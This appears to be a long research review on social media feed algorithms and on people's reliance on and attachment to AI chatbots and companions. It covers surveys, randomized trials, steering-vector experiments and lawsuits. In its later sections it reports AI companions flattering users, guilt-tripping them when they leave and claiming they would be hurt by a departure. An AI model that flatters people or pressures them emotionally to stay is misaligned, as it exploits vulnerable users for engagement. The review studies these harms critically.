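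The experiment that pushed hostile posts down the feed also shows that removing content can change attitudes, so the asymmetry between turning a ranked feed on and turning it off is not a general rule about feeds. Pushing hostile posts down removes them from view whoever wrote them, whereas a chronological feed still shows those from accounts the user follows. That difference fits the explanation about followed accounts, though the two experiments measured different attitudes.

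A single session with a slanted feed seems to do much less. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a YouTube-like website with real videos. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they made the recommendations either politically balanced or slanted. People watched for an average of 23 minutes and then answered questions about their opinions, according to the University of Pennsylvania. The slanted recommendations had no detectable polarising effect.

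This is good evidence that an evening of partisan recommendations doesn't radicalise the typical viewer. Audits of YouTube, which found its recommendations more moderate than people's own choices, are consistent with this. But 23 minutes is very short compared with seven weeks on X, and a session on a researcher's website doesn't change which accounts someone sees next month. If feeds change opinions slowly, through the sources people pick up along the way, this kind of experiment wouldn't detect the effect.

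### X's feed since 2023

The 2023 experiment took place more than six months after Elon Musk bought Twitter and about a year before he endorsed Trump. X has changed its software since then, and the feed it described in 2026 may rank posts quite differently from the one that participants used. The news has changed too. The experiment therefore can't establish whether switching on today's algorithm would move people to the right, or by how much.

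An earlier study, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Musk owned the company. This is a weak reason to expect some continuity, since a tilt that appeared under two owners is less likely to be an accident of one summer. But many users have joined or left since 2023, and an algorithm that rewards engagement could favour the left if left-wing posts became the most engaging. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid who commented on Gauthier and colleagues' study for Science Media Centre Spain, also warns that the results could differ today or in another political culture.

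The finding about followed accounts may be more likely to still hold than the one about conservative posts, because it depends on users rarely unfollowing accounts rather than on a setting in X's software. Someone who followed a dozen activists in 2023 could still see their posts every day, even if X has since stopped recommending them to anyone else.

Researchers could check the current tilt within days, without X's help, by recording the first 100 posts in both feeds for a few hundred volunteers, as the 2023 study did. Finding out whether the feed still changes opinions would require another experiment of several weeks, with enough people who don't already use the algorithmic feed.

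## Relying on a chatbot for emotional support

A woman who once asks ChatGPT how to apologise to her sister has tried a chatbot for support. She uses it regularly if she goes back to it most weeks, and she relies on it if she brings it problems she would otherwise take to other people or keep to herself. It is her main support if she depends on it more than on any person.

How often people use a chatbot is a poor guide to how much they rely on it. A man with a close family may chat with a bot every night for fun and hardly notice if it shut down. Another man may open one only on the four worst nights of the year, because he has nobody to call. In most surveys, the first man would rank as the heavier user, and few surveys include a question that would identify the second.

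### How many people use chatbots for support

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults before an experiment reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users (68%) used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, while 5% used software designed for companionship. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same percentages from the same survey. The sample matched the UK census, but everyone in it had agreed to talk to an AI every weekday for a month. People who dislike chatbots probably declined, so the true share may be below 33%.

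American surveys mostly give lower figures. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) covered adults, and *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) covered teenagers. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) and *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) covered people aged 12 to 21.

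| Who answered | When | What they had used a chatbot for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | February 2026 | Emotional support | 10% |
| 1,458 US teenagers aged 13–17 | September–October 2025 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| 1,058 Americans aged 12–21 | February–March 2025 | Advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| 1,009 Americans aged 12–21 | November 2025 | Advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |

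In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 20% of adults under 30 said they got emotional support from chatbots, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over. Only 7% of adults under 30 used chatbots for companionship.

The percentages in the table count everyone who has ever used a chatbot this way. The two surveys of 12- to 21-year-olds also recorded how often they did so. The share who had ever asked a chatbot for advice rose by almost half between early 2025 and November. But the share of those users who asked at least monthly was 65.5% in the earlier survey and 42.8% in the later one, which is 8.6% and 8.2% of all young people. The surveys therefore show no rise in regular use, and the growth was among people who ask less than once a month. The samples were small and the wording changed slightly, so the surveys could have missed a modest rise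 in regular use. In November, about 1% of all the young people surveyed asked for such advice daily or almost daily.

Some surveys produce much higher numbers. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by Robb and Mann for Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, in which roughly three-quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half did so at least a few times a month. But these figures include teenagers who used companions for entertainment rather than support. Even among 404 people who regularly used companion apps, MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* reports that only 12% had turned to them because of loneliness and 14% used them to discuss personal issues and mental health.

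Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* describes a survey of 507 adults for George Mason University, which found that 53.6% used chatbots to manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. That figure is hard to believe for all American adults, because Pew found that 51% of them don't use chatbots at all, according to The Next Web (2026).

Surveys rarely include questions about reliance itself. Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) reports a survey of 750 people in the UK, in which nearly 1 in 20 (roughly 37 people) said they relied on AI for emotional support. About 1 in 50 (roughly 15 people) had chosen to spend time with an AI companion over a real person. These figures are only a rough indication, because the numbers are small and the post doesn't explain how the sample was recruited, but they suggest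 that relying on a chatbot for support is much less common than having tried one.

### What the companies' records show

AI companies can measure emotional use by counting conversations instead of asking people to remember them. Anthropic found that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude were "affective", a category that covers interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%, according to *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025). United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were for games and role-play. OpenAI's researchers called the 1.9% "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*.

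Messages of this kind were only 1.9% of the total, but ChatGPT users sent over 2.5 billion messages a day, so that share comes to about 47.5 million. If each person who sent such messages sent 10 a day, that would be about 4.75 million people daily. If each sent 50, it would be about 950,000. The number over a month would be higher, since different people would send them on different days.

The records don't show how many of these people rely on ChatGPT. A million people who each vent once a fortnight and a smaller number who confide in it for hours every night could produce the same total. Sorting messages by subject also misses some emotional support. If a widower talks to a chatbot about football every evening because he is lonely, his messages would probably be classified under football. The purpose of a conversation can also change. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot*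 (2025) reports that Anthropic noticed long counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship, though the person hadn't come for that.

### The Character.AI study

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, including film heroes, romantic partners and therapists. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the service. Just under 12% named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. But when participants described their relationship with the chatbot in their own words, 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner", including nearly half of those who had named a different main reason.

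People may come to a chatbot for entertainment and gradually begin to treat it as a companion, or they may be too embarrassed to choose "companionship" from a list. Some may just be describing a story. For example, a woman who plays a knight's wife in a role-play will call the knight her husband without depending on him for anything.

Language models identified requests for emotional or social support in 80% of the chat sessions that 237 participants donated, and romantic or intimate role-play in 68%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companion-like talk can be part of a story. The 51% is therefore good evidence that people's chats are more social than their stated motives suggest, but it doesn't mean that half of Character.AI's users rely on it for support.

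The researchers also asked about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, social support and belonging, and combined the answers into a measure of well-being. People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being. Among people who used chatbots equally intensively, those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than the others.

Intense companionship users were about as happy as casual ones, whereas among people with other motives, more intense users reported higher well-being. In the study's model, one extra unit of intensity goes with 0.30 more well-being for people with other motives. For companionship users, the model adds −0.31 to that, leaving −0.01. Companionship users who disclosed more about themselves, however, reported lower well-being (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30 per unit of disclosure). Both patterns rest on the roughly 130 people who named companionship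 as their main motive, and neither appeared when the researchers classified people by the participants' own descriptions instead.

People with few close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they reported much lower well-being. There was no sign that having few friends mattered less to the well-being of companionship users, as it should have if chatbots made up for missing friends.

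Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), a summary from the university's AI institute, goes further and links intense use among people with small networks to poor well-being. The underlying paper's figures don't support that wording. More intense use was associated with higher well-being on average, and the association was stronger for people with few offline ties. Zhang and colleagues describe the same statistic as a sign that friends make less difference to the well-being of heavy chatbot users. People with few ties still had lower well-being overall, whether or not their chatbot use contributed.

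The survey can't show whether people became unhappy before or after they started using chatbots for companionship, and the researchers mention both possibilities. Something else, such as a divorce, could also cause both the unhappiness and the chatbot use. People could be less happy than average even while a chatbot was helping them, just as people who take painkillers tend to be in more pain than people who don't.

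For *Living with AI Companions*, the same team surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered again after an average of 12 months. Those who had used chatbots intensively at the start used them more for companionship at the second survey, even after the researchers accounted for how they had used them originally. This is some evidence that frequent use can develop into companionship.

But heavier use at the start had no detectable direct link with well-being a year later, only an indirect one. People who were using chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. Multiplying these two associations (−0.17 × 0.14) gives a tiny effect of about −0.02 standard deviations. The researchers also measured time with other people only in the second survey, so the pattern fits people who turned to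 a chatbot after losing friends during the year just as well as people who neglected their friends for one.

In a randomized experiment by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks of regular conversations with an AI brought no discernible benefit to people's mental or social health. However, the participants were drawn from the general public, so the experiment may have missed a benefit to people with depression.

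### Does chatbot therapy work?

The best-known evidence on people with a diagnosis comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers built to deliver therapy. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes this as the first trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT. The researchers recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned them to use Therabot or join a waiting list.

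Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that after four weeks, symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating had fallen more in people who used Therabot, a therapy chatbot, than in people who waited. Users said they trusted it about as much as they would a mental health professional. Landes reports in *Therabot Trial Demonstrates Promising Mental Health Benefits in First AI Therapy Study* that depression symptoms fell by up to 51%.

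The 51% drop in symptoms overstates Therabot's effect if it only compares people before and after they used the chatbot. People often join a trial when they feel especially bad, and some would have felt better a month later anyway. For example, if symptoms had fallen by 51% with Therabot and 20% on the waiting list, only 31 percentage points would be due to the chatbot.

Even that difference would include the effects of attention, routine and hope, which a person on a waiting list doesn't get. What a trial can establish depends on what the other group receives:

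| The other group gets | If the chatbot group does better, then |
|---|---|
| A place on a waiting list | Having the chatbot is better than waiting |
| A daily diary app | The conversations help, beyond the routine of checking in |
| A general chatbot such as ChatGPT | The therapeutic design makes a difference |
| Sessions with a human therapist | The chatbot could replace a therapist for similar patients |

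The Therabot trial supports only the conclusion in the top row. The result is still valuable because the participants had serious conditions and were randomly assigned to get the chatbot or not. But they were adults who had responded to an online advertisement, so they may have been more open to chatbot therapy than most patients. Four weeks is also too short to show whether people stayed well.

The Dartmouth trial's result doesn't necessarily apply to ChatGPT or Character.AI. Michael Heinz and his colleagues, who ran the trial, wrote that companion chatbots can be very engaging but that nobody has trained or evaluated them to treat clinical symptoms. They also screened people before the trial. A clinic that offers a chatbot can check the conversations and call a patient who seems to be in danger, but a teenager who asks ChatGPT for help at night usually has no adult monitoring the conversation.

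General chatbots may also agree with people too readily. Anthropic's study found that Claude rarely pushed back in counselling or coaching conversations, except to protect the user's well-being. A good therapist sometimes has to challenge a patient's account of a quarrel. Anthropic later trained its models to flatter people less when they ask about relationships, and the rate halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This improvement also shows how much a chatbot's advice can change between versions, so a trial of one version may be a poor guide to the next.

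In the November 2025 survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of the young people who had sought advice from chatbots found it somewhat or very helpful, though most chose "somewhat". The researchers warn that the chatbots' flattery may have raised these ratings. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) found that more members of the public said chatbots mostly hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress than said they mostly help. Neither survey measured whether users' symptoms improved.

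### Instead of a therapist, or as well as one?

A person can use a chatbot instead of a therapist, between appointments, or because no therapist is available. *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* comes closest to separating these groups. For it, Verasight asked 353 American adults in September 2025 whether they would have someone else to talk to about their mental health if they could no longer use a chatbot. Of these, 52.6% said they had a strong network of friends and family, 21.6% routinely saw a professional, 17.5% had nobody else, and 8.3% said they didn't use a chatbot for this purpose. Excluding this last group, 19% had nobody else.

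If 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support, as Pew found, and 19% of those users have nobody else to turn to, as Verasight found, then about 2% of all adults use a chatbot for support and have nobody else. This is a rough estimate, since it combines two surveys and Verasight's margin of error was nearly seven points. It also doesn't measure how many people rely mainly on a chatbot, since people with friends may still confide only in the chatbot, and people with nobody else may have used it only once.

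Young people who already get professional help are more likely than others to ask chatbots for advice. In the November 2025 survey, 27.7% of those who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had also asked a chatbot, compared with 19.2% of the whole sample. They may have had more serious problems and looked for help wherever they could. The published percentages imply that about 30% of the chatbot users had spoken to a physician in that period. The other 70% include people who couldn't get an appointment, didn't want one, or were only briefly sad and didn't need one. Among the chatbot users, 63.3% had told nobody that they asked one, so their doctors may not know what advice they are getting.

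Many people who need mental health care have no therapist for a chatbot to replace. McBain and colleagues note that about 4 in 10 American teenagers with a major depressive episode get no mental health services. In the UK, the Bennett School post cites an analysis of health service data in which 16,522 people had been waiting more than 18 months for mental health treatment. In the Therabot trial, nearly three-quarters of those who got the chatbot had no other treatment at the time, according to The Brighter Side of News' *World’s first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide ‘gold-standard’ care*. The trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, which is realistic for people who would otherwise be waiting. Its results are therefore more relevant to them than to someone who is thinking of leaving a therapist.

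The evidence that people give up therapists for chatbots is weak. About 1 in 5 people in the Bennett School survey had at least once taken a chatbot's relationship or dating advice over that of a therapist or trusted friend. But the question combined therapists with friends, and people who chose a chatbot's advice over a therapist's did not necessarily end treatment.

A health service could test whether chatbots replace therapy by offering a chatbot to a random half of the people on a therapy waiting list and counting how many in each half accept an appointment when one comes up. If fewer people in the chatbot group accepted, the researchers would also have to measure their symptoms, because some might have recovered and others might have settled for a chatbot that wasn't helping them.

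## Attachment to AI companions

Attachment to a chatbot is an emotional bond with that particular chatbot. People who are attached want to return to it and are distressed if they lose it. Someone can rely on a chatbot without being attached to it. A woman who asks ChatGPT for advice throughout her divorce relies on it, but she might readily switch to another chatbot that gave equally good advice.

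Psychologists who study attachment of this kind distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually occur together, but research on addiction suggests one can persist without the other. After twenty years, a smoker may get little pleasure from cigarettes but crave them as much as ever.

A man who enjoys talking to his AI companion and misses it when it is offline may have found something good. If he enjoys the conversations less each month but misses them more, something other than pleasure is bringing him back. That isn't necessarily a problem, since the excitement of a marriage also fades while the bond deepens. But a good marriage has other benefits, such as feeling understood, so researchers also have to measure whether AI companions provide them.

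### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a friendlier chatbot makes people more attached to it. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and adjusted its warmth in three steps:

1. Language models wrote thousands of sample conversations, each with two possible replies. One reply sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, confiding or claiming to have feelings. The other was formal and impersonal.
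2. From these pairs, the researchers trained a "steering vector", a list of numbers that makes the first kind of reply more likely when it is added to the model's internal calculations and less likely when it is subtracted.
3. During each conversation, the software changed the model's internal state at one layer from *h* to *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is the steering vector and λ is the setting. At λ = 1 the model was at its warmest, at −1 it was at its coldest, and at 0 it behaved as usual.

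Giving the model a written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering it, but users can override such instructions. When simulated users asked the models to change their manner, those following written instructions moved about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved less than a quarter of a point.

The vector changed sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as well as warmth. In separate tests, the model's sycophancy rate rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The experiment used milder settings, but people with a warm model probably also got more flattery, and the results can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

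In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five settings, from −1 to 1, and also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy and whether the model retained information from earlier conversations. In a second experiment, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

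The main comparison is between people with a warm model (λ above 0) and people with a cold one (λ below 0):

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first conversation | +11 points |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| How helpful the model was | No detectable difference |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
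| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional and social health after four weeks | No detectable difference |

The points are on scales from 0 to 100. On this evidence, a warmer manner makes people feel more attached and want more AI companionship later, but doesn't make them healthier. The estimate for emotional health is precise enough to rule out an average difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction.

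### Did wanting separate from liking?

Kirk and colleagues report that the warm model's appeal declined while attachment to it grew, but the average changes were small. The warm model's engagingness rating fell by 0.17 points per conversation, or about three points over the month, while the cold model's rose by 0.19 points per conversation. More than half of the decline in the warm model's lead therefore came from people getting used to the cold model.

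Sadness at parting rose in every group, by an average of 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster with warmer models. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model for good. On the previous three Fridays, they were parting from it only for the weekend. The increase may therefore reflect a bigger loss rather than a stronger bond. This doesn't affect the six-point gap between warm and cold models, because both groups faced the same ending.

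People felt less understood as the month went on, which is the better evidence that these weren't ordinary deepening friendships. Their ratings of how understood they felt fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warmer models.

At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or leave immediately. Although they weren't paid for the extra time, 44% said goodbye. Their average score for sadness at parting was 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who left. In the single-conversation experiment, the odds of a goodbye were about half as high, which means roughly 28% of people said goodbye. Some of the goodbyes were probably just good manners, but manners alone don't easily explain why goodbyes were more common after a month of conversations.

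How often people said goodbye to the models did not closely match their survey answers. People said goodbye most often to moderately warm models, but also quite often to the coldest, so the overall difference between warm and cold models wasn't significant. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other settings.

The researchers also found that wanting rose while liking fell in 23% of participants. They call this a signal of dependency, which seems too strong. They counted any rise in wanting paired with any fall in liking, however slight. By their figures, about 68% of participants grew sadder at partings and 41% came to like the model less. If the two changes were unrelated, about 28% of participants would show both, slightly more than the 23% observed.

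Comparing the groups is more informative, because the result doesn't depend on where that baseline lies. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm model instead of a cold one. The difference was one more person in every 11 when those who discussed personal matters with a warm model were compared with those who discussed policy with a cold one.

People liked the model most, and became most attached to it, when its warmth was set to about λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, it put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking, with the median 2025 model at about λ = 0.28. They suggest that companies may be causing this by training models on people's ratings of single conversations, since warm models have their largest advantage in the first conversation.

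People who discussed personal matters also scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy. Part of that gap may arise because one question was whether they had acted on the model's advice, and a policy discussion offers little to act on. The personal group ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than the policy group, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, so Kirk and colleagues think the personal conversations replaced something more useful rather than doing direct harm. The comparison with the one-conversation group is less reliable because participants were not randomly assigned to the different experiments.

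The experiment can't show whether wanting to talk to the model more would lead people to use it more. Participants earned £12 an hour and had to talk to the model on a schedule, so they couldn't use it as often as they liked, and they lost money if they dropped out.

### The four-week ChatGPT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the same length with ChatGPT. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each of 981 people to a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

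None of the assigned conditions made a significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

Only the first of these results is causal, because participants were randomly assigned a voice and topic but not a number of minutes. A participant whose girlfriend left him in the second week could be lonelier and using ChatGPT more by the fourth, even if it had made his evenings easier.

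The null result doesn't rule out small effects, because the trial's 981 participants were split among nine combinations of voice and topic, with only about 109 in each. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial also couldn't measure the effect of using ChatGPT for four weeks compared with not using it.

The two trials agree more than they first appear to, since neither found that changing the chatbot's style altered people's loneliness or general well-being. Kirk and colleagues did find an effect on attachment, but they had twice as many participants and compared a model that claimed to have feelings with one that avoided any hint of a relationship, which is a bigger contrast than one between two voices.

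### Relief from loneliness

There is decent evidence that AI companions make people feel less lonely for a while. In several experiments for *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found that a short conversation with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as one with another person, and more than watching videos did. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. PsyPost reports a trial of 120 severely lonely students in which about 60 talked regularly to Replika, a companion app, following a detailed plan that included sharing their feelings. Those who used Replika became less lonely.

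Feeling less lonely after a conversation with an AI companion might not make someone less lonely over a month. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with students who had just started university. One group talked to "Sam", a chatbot the researchers designed to act like a caring friend. Another texted a fellow first-year they had never met, and a third wrote a one-sentence diary entry each day. The experiment included 296 students, according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* (2026).

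Students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the diary. But at the end of the two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely. Those students were also the most likely to continue the routine after the study ended, which is a counterexample to the idea that people find it hard to stop using a supportive chatbot.

This may be because loneliness is partly a judgement about one's life. A chatbot can cheer up a student for an evening, but she still knows nobody in her seminar the next day. A stranger who texts back might become someone she knows. The Replika trial may have turned out differently because its students were severely lonely, or because they followed a structured plan.

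Over longer periods, researchers have had to observe people rather than experiment on them. 404 Media reports that the laboratory behind the Sam experiment also followed more than 2,000 people for a year and found that higher chatbot use was associated with greater loneliness. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of nearly 2,000 Replika users on Reddit. The study compared their posts from the year before they first mentioned the app with those from the year after, and compared both with posts by similar people who hadn't mentioned it. In the year after, the Replika users wrote more about relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

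The university calls this one of the first causal studies of long-term use. The comparison group rules out some explanations, such as a bad year for everybody. But the 18 users interviewed for the study often said they had turned to a companion when they were lonely or grieving, or after a breakup. If a man downloads Replika the week after his wife dies, his posts will get sadder whatever the app does. Matching him with someone who had written similar posts until then doesn't correct for this, because that person hasn't lost a spouse. The result is a reason for concern about long-term users, but it doesn't settle whether Replika made them worse.

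### Flattery and other people

A chatbot could also affect someone's friendships without making her feel any worse. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report five experiments with 3,075 people on how a chatbot's flattery affects people's views of those close to them. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to support whatever the user thought and another to give several perspectives without taking sides.

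In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two versions, then predicted how a conversation about it with a friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had talked to the flattering version expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (by 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 standard deviations).

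These are forecasts, and nobody went on to have the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show that talking to a friend became harder. But a person who feels she has talked enough may not call her friend at all, and then she won't find out if her forecast was wrong.

The longest experiment lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, most of whom discussed a personal matter with their assigned chatbot 12 times. At the end, those with the flattering version rated their satisfaction with their real-world social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version. The flattering group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew and were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it, but they spent no less time with other people.

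The flattery slightly changed how people judged their social lives but had not yet changed what they did. Satisfaction was a planned but exploratory measure, so the finding needs repeating. The conversations were also about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where flattering and neutral advice would differ most. The effect might be smaller with everyday topics.

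Letting people choose their chatbot's style won't necessarily prevent the problem. When 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. Participants chose after three short exchanges with each version, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that people enjoy a warm chatbot less later on than their first impressions would indicate.

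### Romantic companions

Some people fall in love with chatbots. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 26 who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Twelve of them also shared and annotated key moments from their chats. Some of the relationships were with companion apps such as Replika, and others were with ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

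Many users had started talking to their companion when they were lonely, stressed about exams or unhappy at home. They stayed because it was always available and they could talk to it without feeling like a burden. Most thought the relationship had done them good. One woman took her medication more reliably. Another called the relationship a trial run and said the companion's pep talks had given her the confidence to make friends when she started college.

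Their accounts also include cases where wanting exceeded liking, or at least good sense. One woman skipped classes to chat. Another wasn't sure her companion's love was real, but she couldn't stay away for more than a few days and compared it to taking drugs. Seven of the 16 had broken up with a companion, and five of those seven went back.

Others stopped easily once a difficult period had passed. An 18-year-old who had used a companion to cope with exam stress lost interest when the exams were over. A woman who had started using one after a breakup deleted the app about two months later, once she was seeing more of her friends.

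Several participants had also changed what they expected of human partners. Some had learned to look for a person who listens. One man admitted he now wanted a more obedient girlfriend, and a woman said she had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend. Four of the 16 wondered or believed that their companion might one day join them outside the computer, in this life or after death.

The interviews show that these experiences happen but can't show how common they are. Chen and Hiniker recruited people through online communities and approached others who had spoken publicly about their relationships, so people who tried an AI companion briefly and lost interest were unlikely to take part. They also warn against treating the effects participants reported as causal. For example, the woman who made friends at college might have made them anyway.

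### Companions that plead

Human relationships often end without anyone deciding to end them, when people move away or lose touch. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, point out that a chatbot relationship has no such natural ending and can go on indefinitely unless the user leaves. Some Replika users feel guilty about leaving. One wrote on Reddit that he cared what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to her. Some companions make leaving harder by telling users that they would be hurt or frightened if the user left.

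*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the chatbot replied with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting that it had something to show them. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, such replies increased users' engagement after they said goodbye by up to 14 times.

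The multiple is large partly because people normally do almost nothing after saying goodbye. The researchers traced the effect to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, and this matters more for the distinction between liking and wanting than its size does. A company that looked only at the length of conversations would count the extra minutes as a success, though the user spent them annoyed.

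In the experiments, people stayed a few minutes longer in one conversation. This doesn't show that pleading makes people more attached over months, and pleading could easily drive some of them away. A chatbot could also be designed to let people leave. Knox and colleagues mention a version of the Tamagotchi, the digital pet of the 1990s, that grows up, finds a partner and leaves home, so its owner can stop looking after it without feeling she has abandoned it.

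### Sudden losses

A company that changes or withdraws an AI companion creates a natural test of users' attachment to it. All the users lose it at the same moment, regardless of what else is happening in their lives, so if their distress rises immediately afterwards, the loss is the likely cause.

In February 2023 Replika's maker, Luka, abruptly removed erotic role-play from the app. Users said their companions had turned cold overnight, and many described the change as a rejection or a bereavement. Luka restored the feature to existing users in March. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that users thought the companion had lost its identity, and that those who thought so mourned it and valued the "new" one less.

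The withdrawal of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wasn't designed as a companion, had a similar effect. The company removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it released GPT-5, but brought it back for paying users within days after they protested. It retired the model for good in February 2026, when it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that share would still amount to hundreds of thousands of people. Huiqian Lai studied the campaign to keep the model, and Chen and Hiniker summarise her finding that people who saw it as a companion could experience its withdrawal as a betrayal or even a death.

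Smaller changes can also hurt users. One of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed lost part of a long conversation to a technical fault, and later learned it might be permanently lost. Another argued with her companion whenever new safety rules made it more reserved. Reminders that the companion is an AI are meant to discourage overuse, but to some participants they felt like a partner pulling away.

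These events are good evidence that some people's attachment is real, since people rarely grieve for a tool they can easily replace. But they don't reliably indicate how many people feel this way, because the ones who posted were probably the most upset. They also can't show whether the companion had been good for its users, because people can miss a harmful drug as well as a good friend. Telling these apart would require knowing how the same users were doing six months later. If most were sleeping better and seeing more of their friends, losing the companion may have helped them.

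### The lawsuits over deaths

Several families have sued chatbot companies after a relative's suicide. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in a federal court in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on one of its characters, that the company had designed the app to draw children into such relationships, and that this had contributed to his death. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

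In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed. She declined to rule, at that stage, that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. A judge at this point in a case assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would justify a trial, so her decision wasn't a finding that the app had harmed Garcia's son. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury would decide what had caused her son's death.

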